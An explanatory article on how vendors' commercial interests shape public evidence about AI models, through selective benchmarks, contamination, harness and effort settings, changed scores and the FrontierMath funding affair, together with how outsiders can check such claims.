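# Commercial distortion of public evidence about AI capabilities and risks

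## What is commercial distortion of the evidence about AI?

Commercial distortion of the evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when people who stand to gain from a belief about AI shape the evidence for it, with or without lying, so that the public forms a view that the full evidence would not support. The problem is acute for AI because so much of the evidence comes from interested parties. Companies test their own models and publish the scores. Some of the organisations that rank models take money from the companies they rank, and companies and lobby groups pay people to praise products or policies.

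A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. A company has a motive to call its model excellent whether the model is excellent or mediocre, so the claim alone is weak evidence of the model's quality. Readers have to look at how the company got its evidence.

### How people test AI models

A *vendor* is a company that builds or sells an AI model or product, and a *capability claim* is a public statement about what a model can do or how well. Most capability claims are based on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists the people who rely on these scores, including researchers, engineers, managers choosing a product, regulators, and journalists covering the field.

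In a *vendor-run evaluation*, the company that sells the model runs the test or reports its results. In a *third-party evaluation*, someone else runs the test, even if the vendor pays for it, so the tester is not necessarily independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a stricter standard for people who audit AI companies: they should be free of commercial influence, and lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit.

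Test questions or answers sometimes get into a model's training data. This is *contamination*, and it inflates the score, because the model can then recall an answer it should have had to work out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the general problem in one line:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

The published score is s, and q is the model's real quality, which the public never observes directly. B is the benchmark's validity, which falls as models master the easier questions and the test stops distinguishing strong models from one another, so noise matters more. Random noise is ε, and ξ is systematic bias from contamination, from training aimed at the benchmark's format, or from flaws in the test itself. Noise can raise or lower any model's score, but contamination raises it, and running the same test again does not remove that effect.

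The usual defence is a *holdout set*: test questions kept from the vendor, so that nobody can prepare a model for them.

### One launch, from the announcement to the legislature

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weights model for software work, which means that anyone can download and run it. Amazon (2026) announced that Ergo ranks first among American open-weights models on "all seven coding benchmarks we report". The claim covers only the benchmarks Amazon reported, and readers cannot tell whether Amazon tested Ergo on others and left out the results.

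In the benchmark tables below the claim, Amazon put a dagger beside figures from independently run public leaderboards and left its own runs unmarked, which is more than many vendors do. Every figure for the coding benchmark DeepSWE is Amazon's own, including its rivals' scores. Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks at the first attempt, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9%) and ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (71.3%). Readers cannot tell from the chart how carefully Amazon set up the competing models.

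Amazon also reported a test called FMR-Bench, which draws on tasks from its own businesses. It described these tasks as held out, because it keeps their data out of training, and as the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform. This is a weaker safeguard than a holdout set in the sense above, since the vendor itself holds the questions. Kimi beats Ergo by 3 to 14 points on all three public benchmarks that Amazon charted, but Ergo beats Kimi on FMR-Bench by 65.4 to 58.6. Kimi's developers may have trained it too closely on public tests, or Amazon's tasks may resemble the work for which Amazon built Ergo. An outsider cannot separate the two explanations. FMR-Bench is not purely promotional, though, since Ergo also scores 20 points below Opus 5.5 on it.

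On the AutomationBench-AA leaderboard, which an outside group runs, Ergo came second with 70.0, half a point above Opus 5.5. This gives some independent support to a claim made by a party with a commercial interest. But a leaderboard's readers often cannot tell whether the ranked model is the one on sale. For example, Meta failed to make clear that its Llama 4 entry on the Arena leaderboard was a version customised to please human voters, according to a statement by the leaderboard's operators that Willison (2025) reproduced.

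Paid posts are another channel, though none have been reported in the Ergo case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* describes one vendor's use of them. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid for largely pro-industry posts. Most of the posts had no label, so readers could mistake them for unpaid opinions.

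A reporter can repeat a vendor's figures accurately without having tested the model. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) passed on, with clear attribution, Amazon's description of the model as "capable, fast and cost-efficient" and its statement that Ergo performs "strongly" on three benchmarks. On one of the three, Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, Ergo scored 21.3 against 67.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and came fourth of the eleven models shown. "Strongly" is accurate in comparison with most open-weights models, but it is an odd word for a score so far below the leaders. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) was more useful to a buyer because it gave the FMR-Bench scores of both Ergo and Opus 5.5 and noted that Kimi was ahead on two coding tests.

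By the time the claim reaches a buyer, it may have shrunk to "the best American open model for coding". A legislator deciding whether to favour domestic open models may hear the same words from a lobbyist or an adviser. Neither is likely to see the daggers. Scores do reach audiences like these. Esposito and Zhang note that companies put them in press releases and that they appear in regulatory filings, and Branford and Kraft point out that the European Union's AI Act requires benchmarking of the accuracy of high-risk systems.

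Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe six kinds of actor in this traffic. The table adapts their account.

| Actor | What they can see | What limits or pulls on them |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Internal tests, user data and sales, plus everything public | Customers and investors reward high scores |
| Evaluators | Results from the models they can get access to | Some sell services to the vendors they test |
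| Media | Scores, launches, incidents, government action | Selective coverage makes some results loud and others quiet |
| Buyers | Leaderboards, news, their own experience | They cannot assess most capabilities directly |
| Funders | Scores, adoption, press sentiment, past incidents | Their money goes to high scorers, which makes scoring high more valuable |
| Regulators | Leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports | They cannot observe capabilities or user satisfaction directly |

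Only vendors see both the private results and the public ones. Evaluators may not close this gap, because they depend on vendors for access and can have their own stake in the results. That stake is not always financial, and critics of AI can have one too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists political and ideological conflicts of interest alongside financial ones, and describes the non-financial conflicts as harder to identify and contain, since disclosure and recusal work best for financial ones.

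### Why buyers depend on other people's word

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. You can judge a coat before you buy it and a restaurant once you have eaten there, but you may be unable to judge a *credence good* even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni and explain it with car repair. If a mechanic replaces the engine and the car runs again, the driver cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have fixed it.

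Sellers exploit this. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

Dave and colleagues apply the term to AI, where benchmark scores stand in for capabilities that buyers cannot assess. The term fits only partly, because buyers can judge some things by experience, such as whether a program crashes or a chatbot is slow. It is much harder for them to tell whether a fluent answer is correct, or whether a rival's model would have done better. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) also treats paid access to language models as a credence good, because customers struggle to verify the quantity they are paying for.

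Users can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers. Each submitted real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had forecast that it would cut their completion time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

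The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers were probably faster with AI by then, though the follow-up experiment was compromised because many refused to work without it. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant to credence goods. In the original experiment they were wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though they were using the tools daily on code they knew well. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) points the same way, less strongly. It reports a survey of 2,898 engineers in which 86% were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot while around 60% reported saving less than an hour with it, so satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved.

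Users who cannot rely on their own impressions of AI systems will rely on numbers that others give them. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial market in which participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any information about quality, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. When the researchers showed an accuracy score for each system, participants steered away from the poor ones, even though the score covered only one of the two things that determined quality. Because a published score can change what people choose, it is useful to buyers, and it also gives vendors a reason to care which score buyers see.

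### Who paid, who controlled the test, and what is missing

A true figure can mislead by leaving out any of three facts. To illustrate all three, suppose a vendor called Halden sells a model that checks contracts for lawyers. On a test of 200 contracts, Halden's model gets 164 right and its rival's gets 158. Halden advertises 82% against 79%, and both figures are correct.

- **Who paid.** A consultancy published the result, and Halden paid the consultancy, which hopes for more work. Readers give the figure the trust they would give a disinterested tester.
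- **Who controlled the test.** Halden chose the contracts. All 200 are leases, which its model handles well, and a law firm that mostly deals with mergers learns nothing from them.
- **Which results are missing.** Halden ran five tests of equal size and published one. On the other four its model averaged 70% and the rival's 78%. Over all five the rival leads by 78.2% to 72.4%.

Disclosing one of these facts does not disclose the others. Even if Halden prominently disclosed that it had funded the study, readers would still not know about the leases or the four missing tests.

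OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The contributing mathematicians did not know this, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Vendors often keep control even when outsiders do the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Unfavourable results may also go unpublished, since sellers generally have an incentive to reveal what is favourable and hide the rest, as Erlei and colleagues point out.

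A paper can be open about all three. In *IBIB* (2026), employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, rank eleven systems from other companies, including competitors. They state that Iterate.ai funded the study, paid the $245.99 in running costs and built the benchmark for internal use, and that the paper contains none of the internal results. They also acknowledge that "a private corpus is unfalsifiable by the reader", meaning that nobody outside can check questions that remain secret. These disclosures tell readers where to be careful but do not let them repeat the test. Any secret test set has the same problem, because the secrecy that protects it against contamination also prevents inspection.

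### Fraud, honest error and enthusiasm

Distortion differs from fraud, which involves deliberate deception, such as inventing a score or a customer. The two can overlap, since hiding a payment for praise may break the law even if the praise is sincere.

Honest errors are not made to benefit anyone. Contamination, for instance, can be deliberate, but Esposito and Zhang note that it also happens when developers collect web pages in bulk and some of the pages contain test questions. Scores can also diverge from usefulness without anybody making a mistake. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which vendors learn what benchmarks reward and invest accordingly. Scores and user satisfaction drifted apart because the benchmarks weighted skills differently from users, although no vendor in the model had set out to cheat. The simulation can suggest hypotheses but cannot prove that real markets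 behave this way, though it is a reason not to assume that every inflated score is intentional. Commercial interest affects which errors get noticed, because a vendor has much more reason to look for errors that lower its score than for errors that raise it.

Conflicting figures don't prove distortion either. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) cite field experiments in which programmers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week, a METR trial that found a 19% slowdown, and team records in which code review time rose by 441%. They argue that these results are consistent once one accounts for what each study measured and over what period. They also use vendors' material sensibly, flagging the commercial interest each time and looking for corroboration before relying on it. Esposito and Zhang's work deserves the same treatment, because their argument that expert evaluators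 are scarce and valuable rests partly on data from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. That is a reason to examine the labour-market data closely, but it doesn't affect their equation.

Ordinary enthusiasm is probably the hardest to tell apart from promotion, because it sounds identical. The programmers in METR's trial overrated AI though no vendor was paying them to. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median self-reported speed-up was threefold. METR then examined seven people who, on two or more survey questions, had reported at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It could inspect public output for two of them, and concluded that both were overstating. An extravagant testimonial is therefore weak evidence of either a great product or a paid endorsement.

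Enthusiasts can also acquire a commercial interest. Michels and colleagues cite the programmer Peter Steinberger, who in December 2025 described running roughly a hundred AI coding agents at once and in February 2026 announced that he was joining OpenAI, which makes those agents. They keep his account as evidence but advise readers to consider his new job when reading anything he wrote later.

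## How reliable are the results companies report about their own models?

No one has shown that a company invented a score in any of the disputes below. But a company makes many choices in producing a score, outsiders see few of them, and a single choice can change the score by more than the gap between two competing models. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a useful example because the company described many of its settings in footnotes.

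### Which benchmarks to report

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and the best model so far for software engineering. Its own tables only partly support the software claim. Of the six coding benchmarks OpenAI lists, Astra leads on three, including one that OpenAI built, and trails an Anthropic model by 0.2 to 1.1 points on the other three. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models and combines many benchmarks into an index, also put Astra behind. In its *AI in math*, Astra scores 164 for software engineering against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although Astra holds the record in mathematics.

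OpenAI's headline that Astra is the most intelligent model fits only some of the results. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but three Anthropic models beat it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI included the unfavourable scores in its tables, so this isn't selective disclosure (publishing favourable results and leaving out the others). However, a buyer who reads only the headline won't know about those scores.

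Eight rows of the tables are labeled "internal", meaning that outsiders cannot run the test. In four of them, OpenAI compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. These comparisons show that Astra improved on Sol, but not how either compares with other companies' models.

The way a benchmark is built can also favour one model, even if nobody intends it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. By their account, the exam's organisers picked five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. Suppose two models each solve half of all tasks, and a benchmark keeps only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails. A then scores 100% and B scores zero. Wohnig and colleagues are promoting their own testing platform, which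 gives them a reason to find fault with existing benchmarks, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

### Effort, attempts and tools

Current models can use more or less computation before answering a question, and using more usually helps. OpenAI states that Astra's scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it reported the best result among the available settings for each test. This resembles best-of-N selection, which matters most on leaderboards, but is milder. A customer would have to find the best setting for each kind of work, and pay for it, to get all of these scores.

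The version of an AI model that is tested can differ greatly from the one on sale, as happened with OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, tested a preview version of o3. It scored 76% with a limit on computation and 88% without one. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that went on sale the following April scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computation as the preview had used. It also stated that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

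ARC Prize left o3's high-effort results off its leaderboard because the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks at that setting. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks that came back first tended to be easier, so the score would have overstated the model's ability. The same concern applies to any test with missing answers. A vendor running the test in private could publish the 82% and mention the 63 missing tasks only in a footnote, or not at all.

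Repeated attempts raise scores too. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out a program's logic without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the share solved within *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

which for Sol comes to 96% with four attempts. The real figure is far lower because there are many tasks that Sol fails every time, so extra attempts help mainly with the tasks it solves now and then. OpenAI gave both numbers for both models. Had it set Astra's four-attempt score beside Sol's single-attempt score, each number would still have been true and the comparison would have been worthless.

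Repeated attempts can also raise a weaker model's score to match a stronger one's. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes running GPT-5.4 ten times on the hardest problems in that mathematics benchmark and counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. GPT-5.4 scored 38% this way, the same as the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro had scored in the ordinary way.

The largest effect at Astra's launch came from the *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that sets which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra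 scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

There are decent arguments for both harnesses. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ARC Prize argues that a simple harness exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. OpenAI answers that commercial developers fit the harness to each model, and that Sol, which had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, had already beaten Pokémon FireRed using only vision. The 99.9% score is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's tools, but comparing vendors requires scores from one harness. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, on launch day. OpenAI put only the 99.9% in its opening paragraph, and its footnote describes Astra's harness but not the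 one behind the 30.2% it lists for Anthropic's Opus 5. Even at 62.7%, Astra was well ahead of every other public model.

Prompts seem to have mattered less on the coding benchmark FrontierCode. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid needless test files and to aim for "clean, mergeable code", which it says it did not optimise for the test. Even with them, Astra finished slightly behind Anthropic's older Fable 5.

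### Setting up the competition

A company that publishes a comparison decides how its rivals' models are tested. Amazon did this when it ran competing models on DeepSWE for the launch of Ergo. OpenAI's tables combine scores obtained by several methods. For BenchCAD, a design benchmark, the Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications that Anthropic documents. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI rejected Anthropic's modified tasks and grading and used scores from the official settings. Readers can find both decisions by following the footnotes, but the numbers in one row don't always come from the same version of a test.

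For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. When Anthropic's systems blocked Fable 5.1 from answering a question, OpenAI used Opus 5 instead. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, below the older Fable 5's 60.9%. The substitution may have lowered the score, since Opus 5 alone scored only 56.4%, or Fable 5.1 may be worse on health questions. OpenAI's footnote on the substitution does not include how often it happened, which is needed to tell these explanations apart.

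The vendor also chooses which version of its model to test. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview that Branford and Kraft quote that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had earlier denied reports that it inflated its scores.

Some of Astra's comparisons changed after they were published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from the afternoon of the launch with the version online the next day.

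| Score | 3 September, 2:23 pm | 3 September, about 5:20 pm | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI has since restored Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score to 87.8%. The company told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect the models people can use. Noise is a believable explanation for FrontierMath, because the private part of Tier 4, its hardest section, has 41 problems. Each is worth 2.4 points, so Fable 5.1's apparent drop amounts to four problems.

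The reported drop in hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% is harder to judge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra gives barely any detail about the test and omits even the number of items, which is needed to tell whether the drop is noise. With 200 items, the standard error of a 4.2% score is about 1.4 points, so a 2.2-point drop could easily be chance. With 2,000 items, the standard error is under half a point, so the same drop would be very unlikely to be chance.

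Some of the changes helped competitors. OpenAI raised the HealthBench scores of two Anthropic models by one to two points. It also temporarily doubled Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test, then restored the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. An engineer who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are normal because the exact model and settings are still changing in the last days before a launch.

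Independent testers also change their settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the institute let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they kept reaching the limit. But Epoch AI dated and explained the change, gave the benchmark a new version number and reran a selection of recent models.

### FrontierMath: a test that the vendor owned

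In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems that take a specialist hours or even days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and Epoch AI used only new, unpublished ones to guard against contamination. Leading models solved fewer than 2%.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, after the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study problems that its competitors could not see.

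The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing who was paying. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it in time for 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes OpenAI's chart, which gave o3 a score of 25.2% and the previous best model 2.0%. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

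Many of the mathematicians did not know that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that nothing in the contract had stopped it from telling them. In January 2025 one of its contractors complained publicly, and its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Besiroglu as saying there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems.

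Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could still have fitted its model to the test. A company that holds the questions and answers can score every experimental version of its model on them and keep whichever methods do best, without any answer entering the training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a related problem with its own benchmark, which four leading AI companies cited in their 2025 model documentation. It found that models reason well mainly in areas their training covered, and that this produces new forms of contamination.

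Besiroglu's apology also mentioned a holdout set, unseen by OpenAI, that would let Epoch AI verify results independently, but that set was not ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at the time that the institute could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested the model on a holdout set that it was still developing. Epoch AI's formal clarification also describes a set of 50 problems that the institute was "finalizing". It adds that OpenAI would receive the questions in this set but not the solutions, which makes it weaker than one that OpenAI could not see at all. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, no outsider could check it.

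Glazer personally believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, told Meyer's colleague that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking altogether. Their objection to the secrecy about the funding seems right, but that secrecy doesn't show whether the score was wrong.

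On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the version of o3 available to customers, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI suggested that the gap between this score and OpenAI's December figure might exist because OpenAI had used a more powerful internal harness, more computation, or a different selection of problems. The December figure may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

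The change in problems cannot fully explain the drop in o3's score. A quarter of 180 problems is 45, and 10% of 290 is 29, so if the larger set includes the smaller one, o3 solved fewer problems in April than in December despite having more to try. The model or its settings must have differed, and OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that both did. A similar gap had already appeared with the smaller o3-mini. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician reported that it scored 11%, well below OpenAI's figure, and was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

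The December score was most likely an accurate measurement of a system that OpenAI never sold. OpenAI reported 25% in December, but the version of o3 that customers could buy in April scored closer to 10%.

By the time of GPT-5.4, a holdout set let Epoch AI check whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems had inflated its scores, by comparing performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with performance on the rest. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. If its models had learned the answers, they should have done better on those problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on them in the easier tiers (52% against 42%) but much worse in Tier 4 (25% against 55%), and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern in that tier for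 an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

This is fairly good evidence that those two models had not memorised the answers, but the held-out problems in Tier 4 may have been easier, which weakens it. It also cannot settle what happened with o3.

The benchmark also had faults unrelated to OpenAI. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed, to be cautious, that the true rate was 10%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Though an honest and competent tester, it had underestimated its own error rate by a factor of at least four. Every score from the first version,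 whether OpenAI or Epoch AI produced it, rests partly on faulty questions or answers.

Companies that pay for an evaluation do not always get a good result. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its model Grok 4 and supplied the computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and disclosed that network errors had spoiled 8 of the 48 problems. The funding was similar in kind to OpenAI's but came on much better terms, and a reader would need to see those terms.

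### What vendors leave out

Individual cases can't show how common the gaps are. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey, covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. The survey checked these for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant that the report contained nothing on the subject, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 results with little about the method, and a 3 enough detail to make sense of the results.

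Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The gap held for all seven subjects after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the year and the type of organisation. Only 8% of developers' reports, about 15 of the 186, included any information on labour conditions.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations on these subjects, so each paper was nearly certain to contain something substantial. They included developers' launch reports whether or not the reports covered any of the subjects. As Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, the marks also measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its results are right. The seven subjects leave out the coding and reasoning scores that vendors advertise. Some of the paper's many contributors disclose that they had worked on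 models in the sample.

Changes within single companies are more telling because they avoid the sampling problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release at the time of the study. Across the sample, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, as many companies that had shown they could produce these figures stopped reporting them.

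Interviews with ten people at model developers suggest why. One said that a company tends to run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Ten interviews, mostly in Europe and North America, can't establish how common these motives are, but the interviewees were insiders speaking anonymously against their employers' interests, and their accounts fit the numbers. Interviewees also complained that good tests for several of these subjects don't exist, so not every gap is strategic.

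A vendor can follow a benchmark's rules scrupulously and still tell buyers little about an ability such as "reasoning", because the benchmark may not measure that ability well. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or on no definition, and somewhat under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

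Wohnig and colleagues argue that vendors' models should be tested in something like a proctored exam, with secret questions and identical conditions for everyone. That would remove most of the choices described above, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever writes the exam. The FrontierMath affair shows that outsiders need to know who writes the exam and who pays them.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

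OpenAI's announcement of Astra included a hallucination rate from internal testing that nobody outside the company can reproduce. It also included two new theorems about the gaps between prime numbers, one of which shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous record of 240. OpenAI had the same financial interest in both claims, but it published the proofs of the theorems, so outside mathematicians can check them.

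It therefore helps to sort vendors' claims by how much an outsider can verify without the vendor's cooperation. Proofs that a computer can verify are the most checkable. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that software can check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes that had stood since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized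 Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Readers can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean without trusting Anthropic, but Lean cannot check the company's account of who did the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a person and a model solved the problem together, but only testimony describes how they divided the work.

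Benchmarks can have some of this strength too. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a model must settle with a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch assembled the set, so there was no answer key to leak, and a vendor's choice of harness or effort setting cannot make a wrong proof correct. A company could still leave out how many attempts it needed.

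On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of findings by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and three support the security of certain lattice systems. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the proofs are in Lean. Software can therefore check the mathematics, but assessing what the attack means for codes in use takes judgment. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by an outside panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), concluded that the attack does not break the two American standards built on lattices, that it will probably improve, and that organisations should continue moving to the new codes. Most readers can't verify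 these conclusions themselves, but they can rely on the panel instead of Anthropic.

The scores that ARC Prize published for Astra are somewhat harder to check because others cannot see the private questions. But ARC Prize is an outside body, and it ran the test on a commercial model and reported scores for both harnesses. Others can also run their own tests on the same model, as Epoch AI did.

The "Claude-led" discovery in biology belongs in the middle. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists use to edit genes. CNN (October 2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported the objection of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called it "essentially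 the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had steered the search more than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

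Outsiders can test one of Anthropic's two claims more easily than the other. Biologists can check whether the enzyme system exists by looking for it in the databases and studying it in a laboratory, and Mestre's complaint supports its existence, since a human team had found much the same thing. As of early October nobody knew what the system does. The claim that Claude led the search is the commercially valuable one, and the evidence for it is mostly Anthropic's own records of the prompts, false starts and human interventions. Until outsiders can inspect those records, there is no clear way to settle the dispute over credit.

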